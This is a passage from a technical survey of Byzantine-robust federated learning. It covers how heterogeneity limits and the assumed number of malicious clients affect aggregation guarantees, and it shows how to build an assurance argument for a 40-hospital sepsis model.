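
The result is hard to extend to clients that were not inspected. Hospitals that agree to an inspection may have better records or more typical patients than those that refuse. Random selection removes this bias but can miss rare cases. If 10 of 1,000 clients have very unusual data, a random sample of 20 includes none of them about 82% of the time.

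If clients clip their gradients to a maximum length C, a random pilot can give a valid upper bound on the variance, because the quantities it averages have a known range. Half the squared distance between two randomly chosen clients' gradients equals the variance on average and never exceeds 2C². By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over 100 independent pairs underestimates the variance by at most about 0.25C², with 95% confidence. A pilot that measured 0.05C² would therefore support a bound of about 0.3C², compared with the C² that clipping alone guarantees. The pilot would need up to 200 vetted clients, and its bound would hold for a single model. Testing more models requires a wider margin to keep the same confidence in all the bounds together.

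### Measurements on public datasets

Published measurements give some idea of how much clients typically differ. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) measured the dissimilarity of clients' gradients on real and synthetic federated datasets, and found that training converged better when the dissimilarity was lower. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) simulated 250 clients for 500 rounds and recorded the squared distance between each client's gradient and the gradient on all the data combined. This distance was larger for clients with a less balanced mix of labels. An operator could record it in a rehearsal, but not in a live system, where no one holds the combined data.

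*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) reports a more optimistic result, using handwritten characters and Stack Overflow posts. It found that bounds based on gradient dissimilarity were too pessimistic about Federated Averaging. The paper proposes measuring average drift instead, which is how far the clients' local training moves the model away from the optimum once the server has averaged the results. Average drift stayed small, but it is not affected by differences between clients that cancel in the average. If half of the clients push a parameter up by 1 and the other half push it down by 1, the average drift is zero while the variance is 1. The error bound of a robust rule depends on the variance, so these measurements are encouraging for plain averaging but provide little information about the median or Krum.

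Other studies describe the clients' data rather than their gradients. *FedZMG* (2026) sampled ten clients from each of several datasets and measured how far each client's mix of labels was from the overall mix, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes match. The average was 0.24 for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and 1.57 for the photographs of CIFAR-100. *Collaborative Learning of Discrete Distributions under Heterogeneity and Communication Constraints* (2022) compared the frequencies of letter sequences across Shakespeare's plays, and statistical tests confirmed that they differ. Such figures can help rank datasets, but they do not give a value of G, because gradients also depend on the inputs and the model. Finding a significant difference between clients also does not put an upper limit on its size.

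None of these datasets represents a particular group of banks or hospitals. An operator can use the public figures to judge whether a declared G is plausible, but needs evidence about its own clients to support that value.

### Obstacles in a live system

Many federated systems hide individual updates from the server to protect privacy. In secure aggregation, pairs of clients agree on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have updates of 3 and 5 and agree on 100, they send 103 and −95, and the server can recover only their sum, 8. The server therefore cannot compute the bracket or run Krum, the median or the trimmed mean in their ordinary form, because all of these need the individual updates.

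A compromise is to hide updates within small groups and let the server compare the groups' averages. As with bucketing, the groups must be small enough that malicious clients cannot contaminate too many averages. With groups of two, the bracket applies to the variance between the pairs' averages, which is about half the variance between clients if the server pairs clients at random.

Sampling noise makes the bracket harder to interpret. Ruan and colleagues show that the expected variance of honest messages is at most σ² + G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖², where σ² is the noise variance of one client's gradient. If an operator has declared G² = 300 with B = 0, and σ² is 200, honest messages can have an expected variance of 500, so a lower end of 400 no longer refutes the declaration. The server could keep the model fixed for ten rounds and average each client's updates, which divides the noise variance by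 ten but uses nine extra rounds. The error bound for a round also needs an allowance for noise, because it limits the distance to the average of the honest messages, which differs slightly from the true gradient.

Clients' data also change over time. A hospital's summer log does not cover its patients during a winter flu epidemic, and an operator who retrains a model every month needs new measurements each time. Changes in membership can matter even more. If 90 honest clients have identical gradients, adding another honest client whose gradient is 100 units away raises the honest variance from 0 to about 109. The operator can limit this effect by running a trial on each newcomer before admitting it, but the trial cannot distinguish unusual data from malice.

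## A known maximum number of malicious clients

The calculations in the previous section took f, the number of malicious clients, as given. The robustness theorems also assume that at most f clients are malicious, and they provide no way to check this. Most aggregation rules also need the operator to supply such a bound before they can run.

### Where the number enters

f̂ determines how many values the trimmed mean discards and how many neighbours Krum and nearest neighbour mixing use. In bucketing, the operator bases the bucket size on the expected share of malicious clients. The adaptive clipping method of Allouah and colleagues needs no advance information about honest gradients but still needs f̂. Among 100 clients, it shortens the 18 longest updates if f̂ is 10 and the 32 longest if f̂ is 20.

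The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not require the operator to choose f̂. Their guarantees still depend on f, because their proven robustness coefficient κ rises with it. For 100 clients, κ is 5.06 with 10 malicious clients, 36 with 40 and 2,601 with 49. An operator who uses either median therefore still has to declare a maximum for f before stating any error bound.

### Setting f̂ too low

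Suppose 100 clients each send one number, 11 of them are malicious, and the server uses a trimmed mean with f̂ = 10. The 89 honest clients all send 0, and the malicious ones all send 1. The server discards ten 1s and ten 0s, which leaves 79 zeros and a single 1, so the result is 1/80. The honest variance is zero, so a robust rule would have to return exactly 0, whatever the value of κ. If the malicious clients send 80 million instead of 1, the result is 1 million.

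*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, by Chen, Zhang and Huang, proves by counterexample that a rule with a guarantee for f̂ malicious clients need not have any guarantee for f̂ + 1. If n − f honest clients send 0 and f malicious clients send 1, a trimmed mean designed for f̂ malicious clients returns (f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂).

Krum can fail in a similar way. With 100 clients and f̂ = 10, suppose that 87 honest clients send 0, twelve malicious ones send 87 million and a thirteenth sends 1 million. Each update's score is the sum of squared distances to its 88 nearest neighbours, so every honest score includes the distance to one of the updates at 87 million. The thirteenth client is slightly closer to those updates than the honest clients are. This lowers its score by more than its distance from the honest updates raises it, so Krum selects its update and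 returns 1 million.

Chen, Zhang and Huang also construct a training run that diverges. Every client has the loss ½w², so the best model is w = 0. The malicious clients report larger values in every round, and the trimmed mean does not remove all of them, so w is at least t(f − f̂)/(n − 2f̂) after round t. With 100 clients, f̂ = 10 and f = 11, w is at least 12.5 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing, whatever fixed step size the operator uses. Data similarity does not prevent this, since the honest clients already have identical losses.

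### Setting f̂ too high

If f̂ is at least f, the rule keeps the guarantee it has for f̂ malicious clients. But a high setting has a cost even if few clients are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that κ cannot then be below

f̂/(n − f − f̂),

and that Krum preceded by nearest neighbour mixing comes within a factor of 84 of this limit.

The lower bound comes from an example in which f̂ = 20, 80 of 100 clients send 0, and the other 20 send 1. The 80 zeros might be the honest updates, and they have no variance, so the rule must return 0. But if only five clients are malicious and all five sent 0, then the honest clients sent 75 zeros and 20 ones, with a mean of 0.21 and a variance of 0.166. The squared error is then 0.044, which is 0.27 times the variance.

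The next table gives this limit for 100 clients, five of them malicious. It also shows the best proven κ for the trimmed mean and for the median, calculated from the earlier formulas. For the median, the first column is the maximum the operator declares.

| f̂ or declared maximum | Lowest possible κ | Trimmed mean, proven κ | Median, proven κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 4.46 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 2.67 | 7.11 |
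| 40 | 0.73 | 36 | 36 |

Raising f̂ from 5 to 40 makes the best possible κ 13 times as large and the trimmed mean's proven κ about 100 times as large. The convergence theorem for robust gradient descent requires κB² to be below 1, so with f̂ = 40 it applies to the trimmed mean only if B² is below 0.028. Unlike the trimmed mean, the median does not depend on f̂, so declaring a higher maximum weakens what the operator can claim but does not change the trained model.

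Setting f̂ too high also causes error in training, even if the malicious clients follow the protocol exactly. In another construction by Chen, Zhang and Huang, f̂ clients have losses with a minimum at −1, and the rest have losses with a minimum at 0. Any rule that tolerates f̂ malicious clients must follow the n − f̂ clients that agree, so a run that converges ends at 0. With 100 clients, five of them malicious, and f̂ = 20, the honest clients' best model is −0.21. The squared length of the gradient at 0 is 0.27G², where G² is the variance of the honest gradients.

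### The two mistakes in an experiment

Chen, Zhang and Huang measured the effects of both mistakes by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule. They drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, where a small α gives clients very different mixes. Malicious clients sent random numbers from a normal distribution. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of the settings.

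| f̂ | f = 0, α = 0.1 | f = 0, α = 10 | f = 4, α = 0.1 | f = 4, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

With four malicious clients, setting f̂ to 3 instead of 4 lowered accuracy by 43 to 50 percentage points, while setting it to 5 lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The larger loss is more striking because the attack was crude. Four random values all fall on the same side of the honest ones for only about one parameter in eight. For the other parameters, a trimmed mean with f̂ = 3 removes all four, so errors in a small share of the parameters were apparently enough to ruin the model.

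These results support a high setting when clients are similar. At α = 10, setting f̂ to its highest possible value lowers accuracy by about two points. At α = 0.1 and with no malicious clients, the loss is 22 points, a third of the model's accuracy. An operator whose clients differ widely therefore has a strong reason to want a tight limit on f, but those differences also make malicious clients harder to recognise.

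*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025), which tested robust averaging outside federated learning, found the setting much less important. It fixed the true share of corrupted data at 20% and varied the assumed share from 1% to 46%. Most of the methods that use this setting, including the trimmed mean, performed almost the same throughout, and one became worse when the assumed share was too low. This result depends on the type of corruption tested. A trimmed mean that discards 1% of the data has to fail if the remaining corrupted values are far enough away, as the example with 80 million shows.

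### Whether updates can reveal the number

The messages cannot determine f, because malicious clients can follow the protocol exactly for 999 rounds and attack in the last one. An upper limit on f must therefore come from outside the updates, for instance from controls on who may enrol and under what identity. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, make the same point about contaminated samples. They assume nothing about the contaminating distribution, so the data do not determine what share of the sample is contaminated.

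The messages can sometimes show that f is at least a certain number. Statisticians have long known of other quantities that data can bound on only one side. Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988) gives the example of the number of peaks in a probability distribution. A sample can support the claim that there are at least three peaks, but not that there are at most three, because another peak might be too small to show up. Donoho's method finds the smallest number of peaks among all distributions compatible with the sample at a chosen confidence level.

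The same approach can give a lower bound on the number of malicious clients, given some premise about what honest clients send. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) treats a related case, in which part of a sample comes from a known distribution and the rest from an unknown one, and constructs a lower confidence bound for the unknown part's share. If that share is zero, the bound is also zero with exactly the chosen probability, so the operator controls the rate of false alarms. In federated learning, the known distribution would have to be that of honest updates, and an operator who knew that distribution would have little need for a robust rule.

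A limit on the honest variance is a weaker premise that also works. In the earlier ten-client example, seven clients send 0 and three send 10. The honest variance is 21 if all ten are honest and 0 if the three that sent 10 are malicious. The next table shows the smallest f that fits the messages for each limit an operator might declare. It uses the lower end of the bracket from the previous section, computed for each value of f.

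| Declared limit on the honest variance | Smallest possible f |
|---|---|
| 21 or more | 0 |
| 17.3 to 21 | 1 |
| 10.9 to 17.3 | 2 |
| Below 10.9 | 3 |

The count is reliable only if the declared limit is correct. If an operator declares a limit of 5 on the honest variance and the true value is 21, the calculation gives a count of at least three malicious clients when there are none. In a real system, those three might be the hospitals that treat a rare disease.

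### Exchanging one premise for another

A limit on the variance can partly replace a limit on f. Suppose the operator of the ten-client system declares a variance of at most 12 and assumes only that most clients are honest. Two explanations then remain. Either all the clients that sent 10 are malicious and the honest mean is 0, or two of them are malicious and the honest mean is 1.25. A server that returns 0.625 is therefore wrong by at most 0.625, whereas the unavoidable error calculated earlier, with f = 3 and no limit on the variance, is 2.14.

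Conversely, an operator who was certain that all ten clients were honest could return their mean, 3, without assuming anything about how much they differ.

Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, prove that an estimator needs at least one of the two premises. They consider a sample of numbers from a distribution with standard deviation σ, in which an attacker has corrupted a share α. If the statistician knows a tight limit on α, trimming that share from each end gives an error of order σ√α, which is the best possible. A statistician who instead knows a tight limit on σ can achieve the same order of error by repeatedly removing the value farthest from the mean until the remaining values vary no more than that limit allows.

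If neither limit is available, no method can guarantee an error of at most Cσ√α + 1 in every case, however large the constant C. Suppose that nine tenths of a very large sample are 0 and one tenth are 21. If the genuine values are all 0 and an attacker inserted the 21s, then σ is 0, the allowed error is 1, and the estimate must be at most 1. If nobody corrupted anything, then α is 0, the allowed error is again 1, and the true mean is 2.1, so the estimate must be at least 1.1, and no estimate meets the guarantee in both cases.

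The operator of a federated system therefore cannot leave both f and heterogeneity uncertain. An operator can accept a loose limit on f if there is evidence that the clients are alike, and can more easily tolerate large differences between clients if it strictly controls who can join. Without either safeguard, the same messages support incompatible conclusions about the honest average.

### Good estimates without a stated error

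When the spread of the honest data is known, an estimator can do almost as well without knowing f, the maximum number of malicious clients, as it can with f. Jain and colleagues run an existing robust method several times, assuming a different number of malicious clients each time, and compare the results. They need to know the method's error guarantee for each assumed number.

Suppose that, for 100 clients, a method guarantees an error of at most 1, 2, 4 and 8 when f̂ is 5, 10, 20 and 40. On one set of updates it returns 6.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 0. If f were 5 or less, all four guarantees would hold, so the first two results would differ by at most 1 + 2 = 3. They differ by 5.3, so f must be larger than 5. The result for f̂ = 10 is consistent with those for 20 and 40, so the procedure returns 1.2.

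The procedure picks the smallest setting whose result agrees with the results for every larger setting, within the guaranteed errors. Jain and colleagues prove that its error is at most three times the error guaranteed for the smallest setting that covers the true f. A slower version reduces the factor to two, and they show that no procedure based on the same information can do better. The true share of malicious clients must still be below the method's breakdown point. Jain and colleagues leave the extension to gradient descent as an open problem.

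The example also shows that the operator cannot know how accurate the returned value is. If f is 8, the guarantee for f̂ = 10 holds, so the returned value is within 2 of the truth. If f is 35, only the guarantee for f̂ = 40 holds. The truth could then be anywhere between −8 and 8, and the returned value could be wrong by as much as 9.2. Choosing f̂ = 10 does not prove that f is at most 10, because 35 malicious clients could have arranged for the results to agree.

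Luo and Gao measured what it costs to find out. They consider n observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, where an unknown distribution replaces a share ε of the observations. They ask how short a confidence interval for the mean can be if it must be valid for every ε up to 5%. When the statistician knows ε, the best length is of order

1/√n + ε,

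and when the statistician does not, it is of order

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The second formula applies even if the data happen to be perfectly clean. Increasing the number of clean observations from 10,000 to a million then makes the interval ten times shorter if the statistician knows that ε is 0, but only 18% shorter otherwise. Without this knowledge, halving the interval's length requires raising the number of observations to its fourth power, from 10,000 to ten quadrillion.

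Contamination can hide a small shift in the mean. Suppose the true mean is 0.01 and an attacker controls 5% of the observations. The attacker can choose them so that the whole sample follows a normal distribution with mean 0, except among values above about 5.1. Even a million observations are unlikely to include a value that large. The usual standard error for a million clean observations is 0.001, so the attacker has hidden a shift ten times that size.

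This setting is much kinder than federated learning. The honest data are exactly normal with a known variance, and there is only one parameter. Luo and Gao find that the best length also depends on the shape of the honest distribution, so an operator would have to know that shape as well. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended the result to d parameters in October 2026. The width of the best confidence region is then of order

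1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

The first term becomes small only if n is far larger than d. In a federated round, n is the number of clients, which is usually much smaller than d, the number of parameters in a neural network.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that such a region is hard to compute. Their lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, a broad class of methods that use the data only through approximate averages. To reach a width of order 1/√m, such a method needs either exponentially many averages or averages so precise that estimating them takes about d^(cm) samples, where c is a positive constant. Halving the width therefore quadruples the exponent. Fast algorithms can still estimate the mean itself with the best possible order of error, without knowing ε.

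Both papers also assume that ε is at most 5%, so an operator still needs an outside limit on the malicious share. The operator then has to accept either the error for that limit or a bound that improves extremely slowly with more data.

### Drawing clients at random

The limit f̂ applies to the clients whose updates the server combines. In most federated systems, the server draws a new random sample of clients each round, so even a correct limit for the whole population does not determine how many malicious clients are in a given round.

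Suppose that 10% of a large population is malicious and that the server samples 50 clients per round. Each sample contains five malicious clients on average, and an operator might set f̂ to 10 to be safe. The sample still contains more than ten in about 0.9% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this happens about nine times on average, and the chance that it never happens is about one in 12,000. One such round is enough to do serious damage, because with 11 malicious clients, the trimmed mean includes a thirtieth of whatever value they agree on, and they can make that value as large as they like.

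Raising f̂ to 16 lowers the chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 1,000 rounds to about 0.4%. But the rule then tolerates 32% malicious clients when only 10% of the population is malicious, and its guarantee is weaker. The trimmed mean's proven κ rises from 0.84 at f̂ = 5 to 10.1 at f̂ = 16.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a general condition. If the server draws m clients in each of T rounds from a population with a malicious share q, the limit f̂ holds in every round with probability at least p as long as f̂/m is between q and one half and

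m × D(f̂/m, q) ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)),

where D(a, q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)). This quantity measures how far the tolerated share a is above the true share q. For 50 clients per round, 1,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, the condition gives f̂ = 18, slightly more than the 16 found by direct calculation.

The condition also shows when a sample is too small for any value of f̂ to work. For 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, and 500 rounds, Allouah and colleagues calculate that the server should draw at least 26 clients per round and set f̂ to 11. In a test with 30 malicious clients among 150, they set f̂ to half the sample, and training failed when the server drew fewer than 30 clients.

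The guarantee is very weak near the minimum sample size, however. The convergence theorem allows a permanent error of up to 990κG², and the trimmed mean's proven κ for 26 clients and f̂ = 11 is about 62, so the bound is roughly 61,000G². Larger samples help because the malicious share in each sample stays closer to the share in the population. If a fifth of 1,000 clients are malicious, drawing about 200 per round for 500 rounds is enough for an error of the best possible order. Drawing more than that improves the bound only by a constant factor.

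Unlike most of the theorems described earlier, this one covers clients that take several local steps per round. If the steps are small, taking K of them divides the noise term in the permanent error by K. This replaces momentum, which the theorem doesn't use because a client that the server rarely selects has few recent gradients to average.

All these calculations assume that the server draws uniformly from the whole population. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, point out that clients are often unavailable, for example because they have a poor connection or a low battery. An attacker's devices can stay online all the time. If 10% of the population is malicious and always available, and honest clients are available a quarter of the time, 31% of the available clients are malicious. An operator who uses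 q = 0.1 in the formula would choose a setting that is far too low.

Malinovsky and colleagues propose a method that can tolerate rounds in which every sampled client is malicious. In most rounds, clients send only the change in their gradient since the previous model. The server clips each change to a multiple of the distance the model has just moved. If the loss is smooth, an honest client's gradient cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of that distance, so a suitable threshold leaves honest messages intact while limiting how far malicious ones can move the model.

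The weak point is a second kind of round, occurring at random with a small probability, in which clients compute gradients over all their data and the server needs a larger sample. Allouah and colleagues object that the permanent error is inversely proportional to that probability. If such rounds occur once in 500, the error bound could be 500 times as large as necessary. Otsuka and colleagues add that passes over all the data are inefficient in deep learning.

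Their own method, described earlier, avoids unlucky samples by aggregating the stored momentum of all n clients, so f̂ again refers to the whole population. The theorem requires the malicious share to be below

1/(60c(B² + a(1 − p))),

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule, a is the weight given to new gradients and p is now the probability that the server selects a given client. Otsuka and colleagues call the condition mild because it does not become stricter without limit as p falls. But for c = 10, B = 0, a = 1 and very low participation, it allows only one malicious client in 600. A smaller a loosens the limit.

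Their experiments went far beyond one in 600, with five malicious clients out of 25 and a 10% chance of selection for each client. Two methods that aggregate only the sampled updates collapsed in the first pass over the CIFAR-10 data. The stored-momentum method kept training and reached the highest accuracy in most settings, though it did badly with some aggregation rules. The tests included the mimic attack, but Otsuka and colleagues leave attacks designed to exploit the stored values to future work.

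## What an assurance argument can claim

An operator who relies on a robustness theorem has to connect a general proof to a statement about a particular group of hospitals or phones.

### How a theorem enters an argument

The top claim of an assurance argument is about the deployed system, for example that two malicious hospitals cannot raise a model's loss by more than a stated amount. A theorem supports this claim only if its premises hold, so the argument needs a sub-claim for each premise.

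Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat a complex proof as a calculation done outside the argument and use its result as evidence. The evidence first supports a claim about what someone measured or proved, such as "Allouah and colleagues proved this inequality for every (f,κ)-robust rule". That claim then supports a useful claim about the system, such as "the inequality holds for our server, with κ = 0.57". This step depends on a side-claim, here that the operator has matched the theorem to the right rule and constants.

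Sound evidence can still support the wrong useful claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American warplanes in the Second World War. Returning planes had fewer bullet holes per square foot in the engines than in the fuselage, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. But the count left out the planes that had been shot down, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Measurements from hospitals that volunteer for inspection could mislead an operator in a similar way.

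Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram format that SCSC standardised, has separate symbols for assumptions and justifications. SCSC specifies that an assumption applies to the whole argument below where it is attached, while a justification explains a choice at one point and does not change the meaning of the claim. For example, "at most two hospitals are malicious" is an assumption, and "we use mixing because it improved accuracy in experiments" is a justification. If an assumption is false, everything that depends on it loses its support, whereas a weak justification may mean the design is unwise.

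A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The notation shows it as a dashed arrow to its target and marks any element it defeats with a cross. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) worry that the people who judge an argument are fallible and prone to confirmation bias. If an investigation confirms a defeater, the operator has to change the argument or the system, or show that the flaw is insignificant. If it refutes the defeater, the record can stay in the argument for later reviewers.

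If a premise is false, the argument does not support its top claim, but the claim may still be true. For example, the model may be accurate even though the hospitals differ more than the operator declared.

Nobody appears to have published a complete assurance argument for federated learning with malicious clients. The closest example is *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024), which builds arguments with defeaters for language models. Bloomfield and Rushby observed in 2020 that conventional assurance cases worked poorly for systems driven by machine learning and for security applications, and a federated system with malicious clients belongs to both categories.

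Using a robust aggregation rule is not, by itself, evidence of robustness. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), warns that motivated attackers can bypass these rules by adding constraints when they optimise their attack. It adds that clipping and differential privacy help only to some extent and usually reduce accuracy. This warning is consistent with the theorems, which limit the harm malicious updates do but allow them to go unnoticed.

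### An example with forty hospitals

Suppose 40 hospitals with different patient populations train a shared model to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the patient's data into a probability. Software at each hospital scales every patient's data to a vector of length at most 1. In each of 30 rounds, every hospital computes its exact gradient over all its records. The server applies nearest neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, both with f̂ = 2.

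The loss is the log loss plus a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of the parameter vector. The server itself adds the penalty's gradient. An untrained model predicts a 50% risk for every patient and has a loss of 0.69.

The operator chose logistic regression partly because its constants are easy to establish. Whatever the patients' data, the curvature of the loss is between μ = 0.1 and L = 0.35 in every direction. The proven κ is 0.35 for the trimmed mean and 0.57 for the combination with mixing. The operator declares that the variance of the honest hospitals' gradients is at most G² = 0.0175, with B = 0. The standard deviation is then at most about an eighth of the maximum gradient length, which is 1 before the penalty.

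The proof for robust gradient descent gives an inequality for each round. Combined with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which holds here because of the penalty, it becomes

Q(θₜ₊₁) − Q* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(Q(θₜ) − Q*) + κG²/(2L).

Applying it T times gives

Q(θ_T) − Q* ≤ (1 − μ/L)ᵀ(Q(θ₀) − Q*) + κG²/(2μ).

After 30 rounds, the first term of the bound is below 0.0001. The second term, the error floor, is just under 0.05. The bound applies to the final model, so the operator does not have to work out which round was best.

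The top claim is therefore that after 30 rounds, the model's average loss on the honest hospitals' stored records is within 0.05 of the lowest possible, no matter what up to two other hospitals send.

### Evidence for each premise

The table shows how the operator could support each premise.

| Premise | Design | Measurement | Outside bound | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: honest hospitals send exact gradients | Full pass over all records in every round, with no privacy noise | Auditors recompute gradients at some hospitals | None needed | Honest hospitals run the agreed software |
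| Moments: the gradient on one record has a variance of at most 1 | Input vectors of length at most 1 | Software checks every record | None needed | Future patients resemble past ones, for claims about them |
| Heterogeneity: honest variance is at most 0.0175 | Common units and diagnostic codes | Range of possible variances in each round's updates | Medical knowledge of how the populations differ | The limit will hold throughout a future run |
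| f: at most two hospitals are malicious | Separate administration of hospitals' computers | Can reveal too many, but cannot confirm few enough | Contracts, identity checks and security audits | No attacker controls three hospitals |
| Correct code: the server applies the rule in the proof | Small program with a fixed version | Tests against an independent implementation | Formal proof about the program | The compiler and hardware work correctly |

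The operator can settle the noise premise almost entirely by design, by having each hospital make a full pass over its records, which takes little computation for such a small model. The premise would fail if a hospital used random batches or added privacy noise, or if an honest hospital missed a round. The remaining doubt is whether unaudited hospitals run the agreed software.

The top claim concerns stored records and exact gradients, so it does not need the moment premise that a claim about future patients would need. The limit on input length keeps the gradient on one record no longer than 1, so its variance is at most 1. For a hospital with 10,000 independent records, the gradient at a model fixed in advance then differs from the one for its whole patient population by a standard deviation of at most 0.01. A single record with an input vector longer than 1 would refute the premise. The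 operator has not shown that future patients will resemble past ones, so the diagram should include the claim about future patients with a hollow diamond, SCSC's symbol for an undeveloped claim.

The limit on heterogeneity is the hardest premise to support. Design alone guarantees only a variance of at most 1, and at that value the theorem allows an excess loss of 2.8, about four times the loss of the untrained model. A random pilot does not help either, because even 100 pairs of vetted hospitals would leave a statistical margin of about 0.25, 14 times the declared limit.

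Once training has begun, the server can compute the exact bracket described earlier for the honest variance in every round, because there are only 780 ways to choose 38 of the 40 hospitals. If f ≤ 2, the premise is confirmed for that run when the bracket never rises above 0.0175, and refuted if the whole bracket lies above 0.0175 in any round. A single malicious hospital can prevent confirmation by sending an update one unit away from the others, which raises the upper end of the bracket to about 0.026.

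If the operator cannot support the heterogeneity premise, a guarantee that does not depend on it may be more useful than more evidence. *FLCert* (2022) divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model on each and has the models vote. With eight groups of five hospitals, two malicious hospitals can corrupt at most two models, so they cannot overturn a vote of seven to one. This guarantee still requires a limit on f and correct code. It protects the winning prediction from interference but does not show that the prediction is right, and each model is trained on data from only five hospitals.

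The limit on malicious hospitals has to come from outside the updates. Suppose a reviewer points out that one company runs the computers of six hospitals, so an intruder at that company could control all six. The operator has to respond to this defeater. Raising the limit, f̂, to 6 would increase the bound on the excess loss from 0.05 to 0.32, nearly half the loss of the untrained model. Moving four of the hospitals to other companies would keep the original bound. The operator could then record the move and mark the defeater as resolved.

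All 40 hospitals run the same training software, so a flaw in it could let an attacker take over every hospital at once. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, allow an argument to keep a residual doubt only if its risk is negligible, or if it belongs to a class of minor risks that together stay below the threshold for concern. This risk is too serious to meet either condition. The operator has to reduce it, for example through an independent security review, and then declare the remaining risk as an assumption.

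The aggregation code is easier to check for correctness than most machine learning code. NIST notes that randomness makes training programs hard to verify, but this aggregation step is deterministic. Mixing averages 38 updates, including the hospital's own. A likely error is to average 38 neighbours plus the hospital's own update, and the proof would not cover the result. Tests will miss this mistake if the person who wrote the expected answers misread the definition in the same way.

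Bloomfield and Rushby use invented probabilities to illustrate how much the expected answers matter. In their example, an incorrect system passed its tests 33% of the time, partly because the expected answers were poor. Requiring evidence beforehand that the specification was testable reduced this to 13%.

### What a theorem adds when its premises are uncertain

Some reviewers might hold that a theorem with unverified premises adds no confidence. There is a good argument for this in the way Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence. One of their measures of how strongly evidence E supports a claim C is

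log( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ).

Evidence does not support a claim if it is equally likely whether or not the claim is true. Allouah and colleagues' proof would exist whether or not these 40 hospitals were similar, so it is not evidence that they are. If the operator has no other evidence for the variance limit, the theorem does not support the top claim.

Premises often have some support. A reviewer who accepts the proof and is 70% confident that all the premises hold should be at least 70% confident in the top claim. Without the proof, even certainty about the premises would not justify this minimum, because tests cannot rule out every possible attack.

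The operator can also use the theorem to compare designs. In the hospital example, raising f̂ from 2 to 3 increases the bound on the excess loss from 0.05 to 0.09, and halving the limit on the variance halves the bound. The operator can use these figures to decide whether to spend money on security audits or on making the hospitals' records more alike, before knowing the true variance.

This guidance can be wrong because the constants are loose. The proven bound is 0.05 with mixing and would be 0.03 without it, so an operator who looked only at the theorem would leave mixing out. But mixing improved the trimmed mean in Allouah and colleagues' experiments. An operator who keeps mixing for that reason has to accept the weaker guarantee.

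The reviewers are right that an unsupported premise leaves the top claim unsupported. The theorem is still useful, because the operator can use it to work out what they need to find out and which measurements would refute the claim.

### Premises that fail together

Assessors can multiply the probabilities of the premises to get the probability that all of them hold, but only if the premises are independent. Suppose the assessors are 98% confident that the gradients are exact, 90% that at most two hospitals are malicious, 80% that the variance limit holds and 98% that the code is correct. If these premises are independent, the probability that all four hold is 69%.

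Bloomfield and Rushby give a lower limit on confidence that does not require independence. The doubt about a set of premises is at most the sum of the individual doubts. Here the doubts are 2%, 10%, 20% and 2%, so the assessors can be at least 66% confident in all four premises together. They cannot be more than 80% confident in all four, because they are only 80% confident in the variance limit.

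In this example, the truth of one premise can rule out the other. Suppose 37 hospitals send the same gradient and the other three send one that is 0.9 units away. If all three are malicious, the limit of two malicious hospitals is wrong. If any of the three is honest, either more than two of the other hospitals are malicious or the honest variance is above 0.0175. An assessor who cannot tell whether the three are malicious might be 50% confident in each premise and multiply to get 25% confidence in both, but the correct figure is zero because the premises cannot both be true.

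An attacker can also break several premises at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone attacks the company that supplies software to the hospitals and the server. If that happens, half the time the attacker gains control of more than two hospitals and also alters the aggregation program. Otherwise both premises hold. Each premise then has a 95% probability of holding, and the probability that both hold is also 95%, because they fail in the same cases. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 90%, which is too low. But a reviewer most needs to know how well the system would stand up to an attack, and if the supplier is attacked, the probability that both premises hold is only 50%.

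Multiplying doubts is most likely to give false reassurance when several safeguards support the same premise. If identity checks leave a 5% doubt that f is at most 2 and intrusion monitoring leaves a 10% doubt, multiplying them gives 0.5%. This is valid if the safeguards fail independently, but if one stolen administrator's password defeats both, the doubt could be as high as 5%.

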